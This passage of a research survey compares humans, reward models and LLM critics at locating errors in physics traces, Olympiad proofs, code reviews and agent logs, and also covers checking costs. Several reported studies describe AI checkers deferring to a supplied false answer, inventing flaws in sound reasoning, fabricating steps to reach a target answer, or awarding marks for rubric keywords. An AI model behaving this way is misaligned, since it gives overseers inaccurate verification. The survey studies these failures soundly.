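| Question | Physicists against debating models (main study) | Pairs of people (pilot) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first error? | 51.4% | 43.4% |

The 51.4% covers the traces where both teams named a step, and random choice would have produced 15.1%. The debating models agreed with the physicists about as well as people agreed with each other, but the figures are too weak to conclude that the models were as good as another physicist.

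The pilot traces came from only six questions, none of which appears in the main study, and the pilot annotators worked before there was a settled rule on exploratory reasoning. People following the finished rules might agree on the step more than 43.4% of the time. The main study can't be used to measure this, because its 204 annotations cover 198 traces, so at most six traces had a second human reader.

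The 51.4% also seems to rest on very few traces. On 19 traces, the physicists and the debating models chose the same step, and it matched the final label. If the lead author never overruled a step that both teams had chosen, then both teams named a step on only about 37 traces (19 ÷ 0.514), and the 95% interval runs from 36% to 67%. The study shows that experts often can't agree on the exact step. It gives no sign that these models disagree with experts more than experts disagree with one another, but it can't rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

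Yeadon and colleagues report no score for the physicists against the final labels, but the agreement figures set a ceiling. Whenever the teams disagree about whether a trace contains an error, exactly one of them matches the final label. They disagreed on 20.7% of traces, so their two accuracies average at most

100% − (20.7% ÷ 2) ≈ 89.7%

Where both teams named an exact step, their average is at most 51.4% + (48.6% ÷ 2), or 75.7%. The physicists could be well above these averages and the models well below, or the reverse.

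### Eight models without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues then tested eight other models as critics. Each received the question and the whole trace, but not the correct answer.

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
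| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |

Mean balanced accuracy was 0.637, but almost no model in the table scored near it. Two models did well, three scored close to chance, and the rest were in between. Kimi K3 was run with little reasoning to save money, so its score understates its ability.

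Fable 5 gave the right verdict on about 85.5% of traces (200 of 234), compared with a ceiling of 89.7% for the two labeling teams. These figures don't support a ranking of Fable 5 and the physicists. The teams knew the correct answer and Fable 5 didn't, and the teams also benefited because the final labels came from their own verdicts. Fable 5 had a small advantage too, because the lead author had accidentally consulted it on about three disputed traces.

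Localization was much worse, with the eight models identifying the right step in an average of 26.1% of faulty traces. Disputed labels explain part of the low score, since the average rose to 38.2% on the 19 traces where both teams and the final label agreed on the step. The models still failed to locate most of the errors in those traces, although they are probably also the most obvious ones.

Some of the solutions Gemini 3.1 Pro checked were its own, and some that Fable 5 checked were by a related model, Claude Opus 4.7. Neither checker was consistently better or worse on these solutions, though the samples were sufficient to detect only a large difference. In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, most models judged their own proofs less accurately.

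### What the correct answer adds

Suppose a checker of Maya's trace learns that the right answer is 12 items. The trace ends with 10.2, so it must contain an error, and the checker can flag it without reading any of the steps. If two mistakes had cancelled out and the trace had ended with 12, knowing the answer would not have helped the checker detect them.

Yeadon and colleagues found this pattern when they gave the eight models the correct answer. They warned the models that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

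| | No answer | Answer given, marked as unverified | Answer given, marked as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 |
| Exact localization | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.379 |

The gain in detection came from traces with a wrong final answer. On these, average recall rose by 0.299, and every model reached between 0.855 and 0.988. Qwen3-32B, which had been near chance, reached 0.962, close to Fable 5's 0.988, so a weak model can apparently compare two answers about as well as a strong one. The average of 0.796 is lower than the 0.888 achieved by comparing final answers alone.

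On the 24 traces with a right answer and a faulty step, recall fell from about 0.52 to 0.44. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. Excluding all traces with wrong answers, balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the answer and 0.597 with it.

These 24 labels are the least reliable in the study. The lead author had to settle 16 of them, and both teams could see the answer while labeling, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in traces that reached the right answer. Most of the errors were also harmless, with only two of the 24 undermining the argument for the answer. One of those two was in a trace about whether one of a violin's resonance frequencies goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but it justified this with a decrease in an amplitude instead of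 the frequency.

Harmless errors seem to be common in long traces. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how the steps of a trace depend on one another, found that most faulty steps were not used to derive the final answer. Models labeled the steps, though the result held when a different model did the labeling. Knowing the final answer is of little help in finding these harmless errors.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that GPT-4o located errors only modestly better when given a full reference solution, even though this contains more information than a bare answer. The paper used two sets of faulty solutions, one at grade-school level and one from PRM800K. With the reference solution, GPT-4o named the right step in 63.6% of the grade-school traces, up from 54.5%, and in 43.7% of the PRM800K traces, up from 39.3%. A reference solution often takes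 a different route from the trace, so their steps don't line up.

Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the reference solution in the style of the faulty one. This raised GPT-4o's score on PRM800K to 49.4%, and Llama3-70B's on the grade-school set from 49.5% to 61.3%. It lowered the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for solving problems. That model scored 45.0% on the grade-school set with no help, 30.4% with the reference solution and 19.1% with its own rewrite. In its rewrites, it often left the original mistake in place and invented further steps to force the right answer.

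The models also tended to place misreadings of the question well after the step where they occurred, but they didn't do this with plain calculation errors. Step 2 of Maya's trace is a misreading of this kind. All the solutions contained an error, so the study can't show whether the extra information caused false alarms. It also didn't test people.

### When the "correct" answer is wrong

To separate checking the argument from checking the answer, Yeadon and colleagues took 82 traces with wrong conclusions and told seven of the models that each conclusion was the known correct answer. For Maya's trace, this would mean telling the checker that 10.2 items is right.

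With the false answer, the share of traces flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. Strong models were no less susceptible. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of these traces with no answer and 26.8% with the false one, while Fable 5 flagged 83.3% and 19.2%.

The false answer led models to miss even errors they had already located. In 177 cases, a model given no answer had named the exact step containing the error. Models passed the trace in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, compared with 2 when given the true one.

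The reverse experiment paired each of 50 clean traces with a wrong answer from another model's solution. The flagging rate rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 new false alarms, the models flagged a step in the middle of the argument, although every step was labeled sound. They found fault with correct reasoning to explain why it didn't match the supplied answer.

An answer marked as correct usually is correct, so trusting it is reasonable. But reference answers are sometimes wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically defective. They corrected the answers for the questions they kept. In a study without such corrections, a checker would probably be lenient toward a model that reproduced the official mistake.

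The study can't show whether people are as easily swayed by a false answer, because nobody gave the physicists one. But it illustrates why people and models must work from the same information. The physicists had the correct answer when they labeled, as did the experts who labeled Olympiad problems for ProcessBench and the annotators of Hard2Verify. This may well have improved their labels, but comparing them with a model that lacks the answer measures the benefit of having it as well as skill at checking. A fair comparison would test both people and models without the answer, and again with it if a real user would have it. In either case, scores for traces with right and wrong final answers should be kept separate.

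### Grading Olympiad proofs

Unequal information can have a large effect on proof grading. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts grade 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7, with a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. When two experts graded the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

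The best model on a single attempt, o3, was within one point of the expert grade on 76.5% of proofs when it had the same two documents as the experts. Without them, it was within one point on 49.5% and graded nearly a point too high on average. The gap between the experts and o3 is therefore 11 percentage points when both have the documents, but 38 when only the experts do. Even the 11-point gap is approximate, because it compares two single experts with each other but compares o3 with a grade that experts had often discussed and agreed on.

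Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, published a similar comparison in October 2026 with newer models. They planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave 48 proofs. Two experts graded all 48 independently and then agreed on a final grade for each, and 20 models graded the same proofs. The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

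QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the difference in points, so one four-point difference weighs as much as sixteen one-point differences. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The best model reached 0.69 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and no model exceeded 0.53 without them. The gap between experts and models is wider on other measures. The experts' grades differed by 0.62 points on average, while the most accurate model was off from the final grade by an average of 1.23 points. The experts were within one point of each other on 85% of proofs, and the best model was within one point of the final grade on 73%. These figures are rough because they come from only 48 proofs on six problems.

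DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the model that scored 0.69, came last in the physics study because it flagged nearly everything. The two setups differ in several ways, including the marking scheme, but the mix of traces probably also helped it on the proofs. Only about six of the 48 proofs had no planted error, which favors a strict grader, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash graded more harshly than the experts.

More information didn't help every model. Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B all had a higher QWK without the marking scheme. Given only the proof, Kimi K2.5 listed six major flaws in one worthless attempt and gave it 0.69 points on average. With the marking scheme, it gave the same proof the full 7 points in all 16 runs. Ospanov and colleagues think that weaker models look for features the scheme mentions, such as a use of Hall's theorem, and award the points without checking whether the argument works.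 A fair test therefore has to give people and models the same information, but a study that tries only one level of information may still test a model at the level where it performs worst.

Grading each proof repeatedly didn't correct this leniency. Gemini 3 Pro gave most proofs the same grade on all or nearly all attempts, and a majority vote over 16 attempts was no better than a single attempt. Its QWK rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it had to write the strongest case for each grade from 0 to 7 and then judge which case held up.

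### Why a high correlation can mislead

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, report much better figures for an autograder built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had 14 models write proofs for two sets of 30 problems, and both experts and the autograder marked all 840 proofs. The autograder's results correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set.

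These are correlations between the average grades of the 14 models. They show that the autograder ranks models much as experts do, but it could do so even if it misgraded most proofs. A grader that gave every proof exactly one point too many would have a perfect correlation. If the autograder instead misjudged every proof by two points, too high or too low at random, a model's average over 30 proofs would typically be off by only 2 ÷ √30, or about 0.37 points. The models' average expert grades on the advanced set ran from 0.2 to 4.6 points out of 7, so errors of that size would barely change the ranking.

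The results are very different on single proofs. Luong and colleagues also had models sort the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench into four categories from correct to incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%. Averaging is one reason for the contrast. Another is that the autograder had a reference solution and grading guidelines, while the models in the second test had neither. These figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

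The correlation also depends on which systems a study includes. It dropped to 0.87 across 170 internal systems that Google DeepMind had built while preparing for the Olympiad. That is still high enough to be useful for ranking models, but Luong and colleagues recommend that a person check the autograder's verdicts on individual proofs, because it sometimes missed large logical errors and marked down correct but unusual solutions.

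### People, PRMs and critics together

I know of no study that scores people, PRMs and critics on the same traces, though one may exist. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares a PRM with a prompted model on ProcessBench, where people supplied only the labels. Ospanov and colleagues used two PRMs, but only to choose among 16 gradings written by another model. For DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the PRMs' choices were slightly worse than a majority vote.

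The three kinds of checker are awkward to compare because people and critics can use later steps as clues and a PRM can't. To measure how this restriction affects critics, Yeadon and colleagues showed their eight models one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and took the first step flagged as the verdict. Mean balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and exact localization from 0.261 to 0.196.

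That test also required a separate decision at every step, so accumulated false alarms may explain part of the drop. Still, a critic that beats a PRM on complete traces may do so partly because it has seen the ending. A study comparing people, critics and PRMs could have people and critics give a verdict after each step, when they have the same information as the PRM, and then let them revise their verdicts after reading the whole trace.

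## Code: people and critics on the same programs

Errors are often easier to detect in code than in mathematics, since anyone can run a program. They can be harder to locate, because a bug may depend on code the reviewer isn't reading.

### What counts as the place of a bug

Researchers must decide how precisely checkers have to locate an error in code. They can ask checkers to name a line, a function, or a pull request (a set of edits that a programmer submits for review together), but none of these units suits every bug.

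*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) gives the example of a login function. If nobody has registered the email address, the function returns an error at once. If the address exists, the function first computes a scrambled form of the password, and returns the same error if the password is wrong. The developer meant to hide which addresses are registered, but the computation takes time, so an attacker can find out by timing the replies. A reviewer could reasonably blame the early return, the line that does the computation, or the lack of a matching delay for unknown addresses.

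Asking which function is faulty, instead of which line, creates a different problem because the answer can depend on the function's callers. A function that uses a pointer without checking it is dangerous only if some caller also fails to check it. Liu and Böhme argue that it is therefore invalid to judge a function faulty or clean in isolation. They credited a tool when its explanation matched the known cause of a vulnerability, and counted how many findings someone would have to read for each one confirmed. Their own tool, which prompts a language model, explained 39 of 50 known vulnerabilities, with 7.9 findings to read for each.

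A failing test doesn't show where the bug is, so the annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) labeled failed runs of coding agents by working backward from the failing test, repeatedly asking which earlier decision had led there. When two annotators labeled the same runs, they agreed on the critical step far more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa 0.73).

The rules for locating errors in agents' records differ as much as those for mathematics. *TrajAudit* (2026) counts a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so a wrong guess that the agent is still exploring doesn't count. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, judge each step on what the agent knew at the time and ignore steps that only read files. Even with a written rule, annotators don't always agree on where the error is. In *TRAJDEBUG*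 (2026), three annotators each chose the critical step in 110 runs on difficult software tasks, and in 24 runs no two chose the same step. The published benchmark leaves out those 24 runs.

### CriticGPT

In June 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large direct comparison of people and critics on code, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used Python programs that ChatGPT had written in response to users' requests.

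The human checkers were paid contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years of Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. The two critics were ChatGPT, prompted to write a review, and CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained on contractors' ratings of earlier critiques.

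Contractors inserted some of the bugs. In one example, the user wanted a function that makes a list of n separate lists. ChatGPT's version worked, and a contractor replaced it with a shorter expression that repeats a single list n times, so that editing one list changes all of them. Contractors were supposed to check that a critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this check, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the researchers and the critics.

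The other bugs were natural errors, and the set includes only those that a rater had noticed and described before the study began, which gives people an advantage. These bugs were also less severe on average.

Contractors then compared four reviews of the same program side by side. They did not know who had written each review and never rated their own. They saw a description of the known bug and scored whether each review mentioned it, missed anything serious, or contained nitpicks or invented problems. A review therefore got credit for describing the bug even if it did not point to the exact line.

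Both critics caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper plots these rates without giving the numbers, but an appendix chart shows the critics' rates at around 70% to 80%. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On the natural errors, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews 62.8% of the time. The published interval, 60.5% to 65.1%, is a 69% interval. A conventional 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still clearly above half.

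CriticGPT's larger lead on inserted bugs may come partly from its training, which consisted mostly of bugs inserted in the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also beat the contractors and had no such training.

McAleese and colleagues looked through the contractors' reviews to see why they had missed so much, and give three reasons, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know a particular library, and some bugs were hard. The shorter reviews may reflect how the contractors understood the job as much as what they were able to notice. McAleese and colleagues also stress that these contractors represent the people who produced OpenAI's training data, and that some people could surely outperform the models.

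### Invented problems and the human–critic team

The critics also reported more nonexistent problems than people did. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high. Reviews that make more claims are more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose among them with a score that could reward longer ones. The standard setting gave about four comments per program. Every program in the main tests contained a known bug, so those tests didn't measure how often critics report problems in bug-free programs.

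In the team condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and edited it. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The resulting reviews were about as comprehensive as the critic's alone and much more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors. They contained fewer invented problems than the critic's reviews, though more than the unaided contractors'. The contractors therefore improved the critic's reviews mainly by removing false alarms rather than by finding more bugs. Changing the length of the critic's reviews could not make them both as comprehensive and as free of invented problems as the team's. Raters preferred the team's reviews to the unaided contractors' 60.4% of the time. They preferred the critic's reviews to the unaided contractors' 62.8% of the time, which is too small a difference to rank the team and the critic.

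Another test used answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater lowered a "flawless" answer's rating that much only 6% of the time.

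The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all the answers, then 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share that the second raters found without help. The result shows that the critic was good at picking out answers to recheck, but not that people find four times as many errors when they have a critique.

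Critiques from an early model made no significant difference to people's accuracy on harder code. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but gave the critic only one attempt.

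They also trained models that, somewhat like a PRM, gave each program a single score for whether someone had tampered with it. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A verifier that only gives a score and one that writes a critique can evidently miss different bugs.

All these tests used short, single-file programs. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines, which they note can be hard to locate or even explain.

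### Professional developers on small programs

People did much better in a smaller experiment from the same year. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience, all but one of them working professionals. The researchers inserted 48 issues into programs of 75 to 528 lines. The developers reviewed these programs and could run them and their tests.

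Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the inserted issues. GPT-4, given a one-sentence prompt, found 42% on average. In one program, it missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

Both studies used models from the GPT-4 family, yet people did much worse than the model in one and at least as well in the other. The studies had different reviewers and different kinds of errors. Most of the issues Tufano and colleagues inserted, such as duplicated logic or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and only 22% in Java and 36% in Python were functional bugs. McAleese and colleagues selected bugs for subtlety. It would be risky to generalize from either study about how people compare with models.

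Tufano and colleagues also had developers start from GPT-4's review. These developers again found a median of 50% of the inserted issues, so they added little to the model's list, and they mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. Their 24 reviews covered 371 distinct lines, compared with 484 in the 24 reviews that developers wrote from scratch. They took longer on average (56 minutes against 42), although the difference wasn't statistically significant. They reported more issues overall, but two outside developers rated the extra ones from GPT-4 as less severe than the inserted ones.

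With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

### Bugs from real pull requests

The strongest comparison for recent models uses natural errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built the CRBugBench benchmark from the history of 98 open-source projects. It has 1,000 review tasks, each with one known bug. In 500 tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the change was merged. In the other 500, reviewers let the bug through and somebody reported it later.

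Yang and colleagues also had to locate where those escaped bugs were introduced. They took the lines that a later repair had altered and looked up which earlier change had last touched them. This method can point to a change that only reformatted a line. They had a model check 1,168 of these links between repairs and earlier changes, and it kept 736. The researchers then inspected 40 bugs from the finished pipeline and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the available context.

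Each AI agent received the whole repository as it stood at the time and was not told that the change contained a bug. It returned a list of findings ranked by severity. A panel of three language models decided whether any of the findings described the known bug, and its verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 40 reviews (kappa 0.89).

The table shows the share of bugs that each agent described in its first five findings. The last column is the average length of an agent's reviews divided by the share of bugs it found in its first ten findings.

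| Agent's model | Bugs reviewers had caught | Bugs reviewers had missed | Findings per known bug found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 7.0 |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, which Yang and colleagues compare with 50% for people. The human figure is 50% because they built the benchmark from equal numbers of bugs that reviewers caught and bugs that reviewers missed. With 800 caught bugs and 200 missed ones, people would have scored 80% and Claude Opus 5 about 76.5%. Yang and colleagues defend the even split by noting that their pipeline turned up similar numbers of both kinds. But the pipeline finds only bugs that someone eventually noticed, and its filters affect the two groups differently.

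The 64.2% is more informative because it doesn't depend on the split. In about ten minutes, an agent found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that the project's own reviewers had missed, but it failed to find about a fifth of those they had caught. Together, the agent and the reviewers would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the benchmark, if somebody recognized and acted on every correct finding.

Claude Opus 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 comes partly from listing more findings per change, about six compared with about two. If only the top finding counts, the lead shrinks from 24 percentage points to 6 (42% against 36%).

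The extra findings might be unreported bugs or false alarms. CRBugBench can't distinguish the two, so it measures recall but not specificity. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) estimates how often rejections are false alarms for six model reviewers that had to give a verdict, an explanation and a fix for short functions. If 10% of the functions were faulty, 34.7% of the reviewers' rejections would concern correct code. If 30% were faulty, the share would be 12.1%. These estimates use adjudicated labels. With the earlier labels, they would have been 59.2% and 27.3%, so many of the apparent false alarms came from errors in the labels.

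Agents did better when the bug was visible in the edited lines than when finding it required knowledge of other files or running the program. They did worse on large changes. Performance fell by up to 25.5% in two large private company repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the edited lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, but Yang and colleagues calculate that this explains a fifth of the gap. Another possible factor is that the models saw some of the public bugs and their fixes during training, whereas they can't have seen the private ones.

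Human reviewers were better than the agents at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability faults.

Models score much worse when a comparison treats human comments as the complete list of issues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with people on 240 pull requests. The model suggested about 2.4 times as many changes but raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised. The model is old, many of those issues concerned general quality rather than bugs, and the method gives no credit for real problems that the human reviewers missed.

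Counting which suggestions programmers accept avoids that problem, but a programmer may turn down a correct suggestion because it isn't worth the effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human ones. The other 83.4% can't all be counted as false alarms.

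Models can also look closer to people when the task is only detection. In *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review* (2025), human reviewers and small trained models assessed the same 40 changes to a company's C# code. One model came close to the human reviewers at deciding whether a change needed a comment, but the gap was wider for writing the comment. The models usually finished in under a minute, while people took five to seven minutes.

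### Reading the record of a coding agent

Coding agents now leave records of dozens or hundreds of steps, and a reviewer may want to know where the agent went wrong as well as whether its final code works. Rahman and colleagues tested how well six models could locate these errors, using human labels as the reference. The best model identified the first mistake in only 26.8% of software-engineering runs. The two human labelers agreed far more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.73), which suggests that the low score isn't just a result of arbitrary labels.

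In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to a person with a background in software engineering and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Both read 40 records of an agent trying to repair real software, 30 of which had ended in failure. All the errors occurred naturally. The person and the model had identical pages and instructions, and neither knew how any run had ended.

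| | Human reader | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs in which it named a mistake | 23 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Successful runs in which it named a mistake | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Named steps at the largest loss of chances | 2 of 23 | 1 of 19 |
| Named steps that came too late | 18 of 23 | 15 of 19 |

The human reader and Claude gave the same answer on 15 of the 30 failed runs, probably including some in which both found no mistake. Of the 10 successful runs, they flagged only one between them, while two GPT-6 models named a mistake in 8. Some of the GPT-6 flags might be justified, because an agent can make a mistake, repair it and still succeed. But most were probably false alarms, given how few runs the human reader and Claude flagged.

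The last two rows of the table use a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from many points in each failed run and recorded how often it then solved the task. In one run, the agent solved the task in 9 of 32 restarts from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. Step 6 was only a file search, but it led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Three of the four main models that Shen and colleagues tested identified step 17 as the cause of the failure in that run, and the fourth identified step 49.

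By this measure, both the human reader and Claude usually pointed to a step after the agent's chances of success had already fallen. But like training labels made from completions, the measure shows where those chances fell, not where the agent first made an invalid move. A file search can ruin a run even if it wasn't a mistake given the evidence available at the time. In 30 of the 47 failed runs that Shen and colleagues analyzed in full, the agent's chances fell over several steps, so no single step was clearly responsible. The low scores in the third row therefore don't show that the two readers were bad at finding the first error, and a sample of one person and 40 runs is too small to show which of them was better at it.

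## Cost and time for each kind of checker

A checker that locates slightly fewer errors may be the better choice if it costs a hundredth as much. Published costs are hard to compare because the tasks range from marking a grade-school solution to labeling every step of an Olympiad proof.

### Human time

| Task | Readers | Average or typical time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a grade-school solution and name the faulty step | Undergraduates | 1 minute |
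| Judge a web agent's answer | Technology company employees | 4 minutes (when they caught an error) |
| Review a change to a company's C# code | The company's reviewers | 5–7 minutes |
| Review a program of 75–528 lines | Mostly professional developers | 42 minutes |
| Review a short Python program | Paid contractors | 50 minutes |
| Label every step of an Olympiad-level solution | Annotators, mostly with graduate degrees | 90 minutes, plus 63 minutes of review |

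At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, each minute costs a dollar, so these checks range from about $1 to $153 per item.

The last row comes from Hard2Verify, which reports that the longest solution took up to four hours. The averages of 90 minutes for annotation and 63 minutes for review add up to 510 hours over 200 solutions. This fits the published total of "over 500", so the 63 minutes evidently cover all three rounds of review. The whole process took about 2.5 hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step. The 90 minutes are the fairer figure to compare with one run of a verifier, but they are probably still too high for finding the first error alone, because the annotators also labeled every later step.

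### Model fees

Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *DATUM* (Wang, 2026), a study of checking answers to map questions, lists prices from November 2026. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost a twentieth of that. A critic that reads a 5,000-token trace and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore costs 11 cents with the larger models and about half a cent with the smaller ones.

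Most of that fee pays for generating text. A conventional PRM generates none, so it should cost far less to run than a critic of the same size. Dollar figures for PRMs are scarce because researchers usually run them on their own hardware.

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues paid $117.77 to have GPT-5 judge 292 proofs and $3.79 to have Qwen3-235B-A22B do the same. They don't specify whether these sums cover one attempt per proof or all five, though five seems more likely. GPT-5 cost 8 cents per attempt if the sums cover five attempts, or 40 cents if they cover one. On the same two readings, Qwen3 cost 0.3 or 1.3 cents and Gemini-2.5-Pro cost 9 or 46 cents. Grayzel later paid between 3.5 and 14 cents for one attempt by the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

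Whether the sums cover one attempt or five hardly affects the choice between the two models. GPT-5 cost $114 more and gave about 22 fewer verdicts that disagreed with the human labels if the sums cover one attempt, or about 18 fewer by majority vote if they cover five. Each avoided disagreement therefore cost $5 or $6, which is worth paying if the alternative is an hour of an expert's time.

Systems that both write and check proofs can cost far more. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for open mathematical problems, reports a cost of more than $200 per attempted problem, mainly for repeated use of leading models to generate and verify proofs.

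### Can cheap models do the job?

In August 2026, Grayzel published a test of whether grading proofs requires an expensive model. Models graded 200 Olympiad proofs, each with a reference solution, and were scored on how often their pass-or-fail verdicts matched the human grader's.

| Judge | Agreement with human verdict | Fee for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
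| Majority vote of the three cheap models | 85.5% | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | – |

Grayzel concludes that the best cheap models match the expensive ones at 1% to 10% of the cost. That range is right for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash when each is used alone, but the three-model vote cost about a quarter as much as Gemini at its default setting. The test was designed to rule out a deficit of more than five points, so smaller deficits are still possible. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%, while the expensive models had one run each.

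The result covers detection with a reference solution available, and it may not carry over to other tasks. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models without reference solutions. Mean balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading ones, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points on average. The lower fees therefore came with more missed errors, which are usually more serious than false alarms. The small models were also more likely to change their verdict when asked again.

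Better prompting closed much of this gap. Naik and colleagues checked each proof with 12 calls, using eight different prompts, and accepted it if at least eight calls did. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. At the price Grayzel paid for GPT-OSS-120B, 12 calls would cost about 2 cents, less than one call to Gemini.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports worse results with cheap judges. The researchers wanted to build a large benchmark of proofs, but the leading models were too expensive. The smaller models they tried, including GPT-OSS-120B, were either too inaccurate or biased toward the proofs of particular models. Such a bias would ruin a benchmark meant to rank models, even if overall agreement with human graders looked acceptable.

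### Cost per located error

A checker with a lower price per trace can cost more per located error. Wang planted one error in each of 283 correct answers to map questions and tested two ways of prompting a critic. The critic located 50 of the errors when it judged the answer as a whole, with a list of error types to look for, and 229 when it labeled every sentence. In Wang's main test with GPT-6 Sol, the whole-answer prompt cost 0.5 cents per item and the sentence-by-sentence prompt cost 0.9 cents. At those prices, the whole-answer prompt would cost about 3 cents per located error and the sentence-by-sentence prompt about 1 cent.

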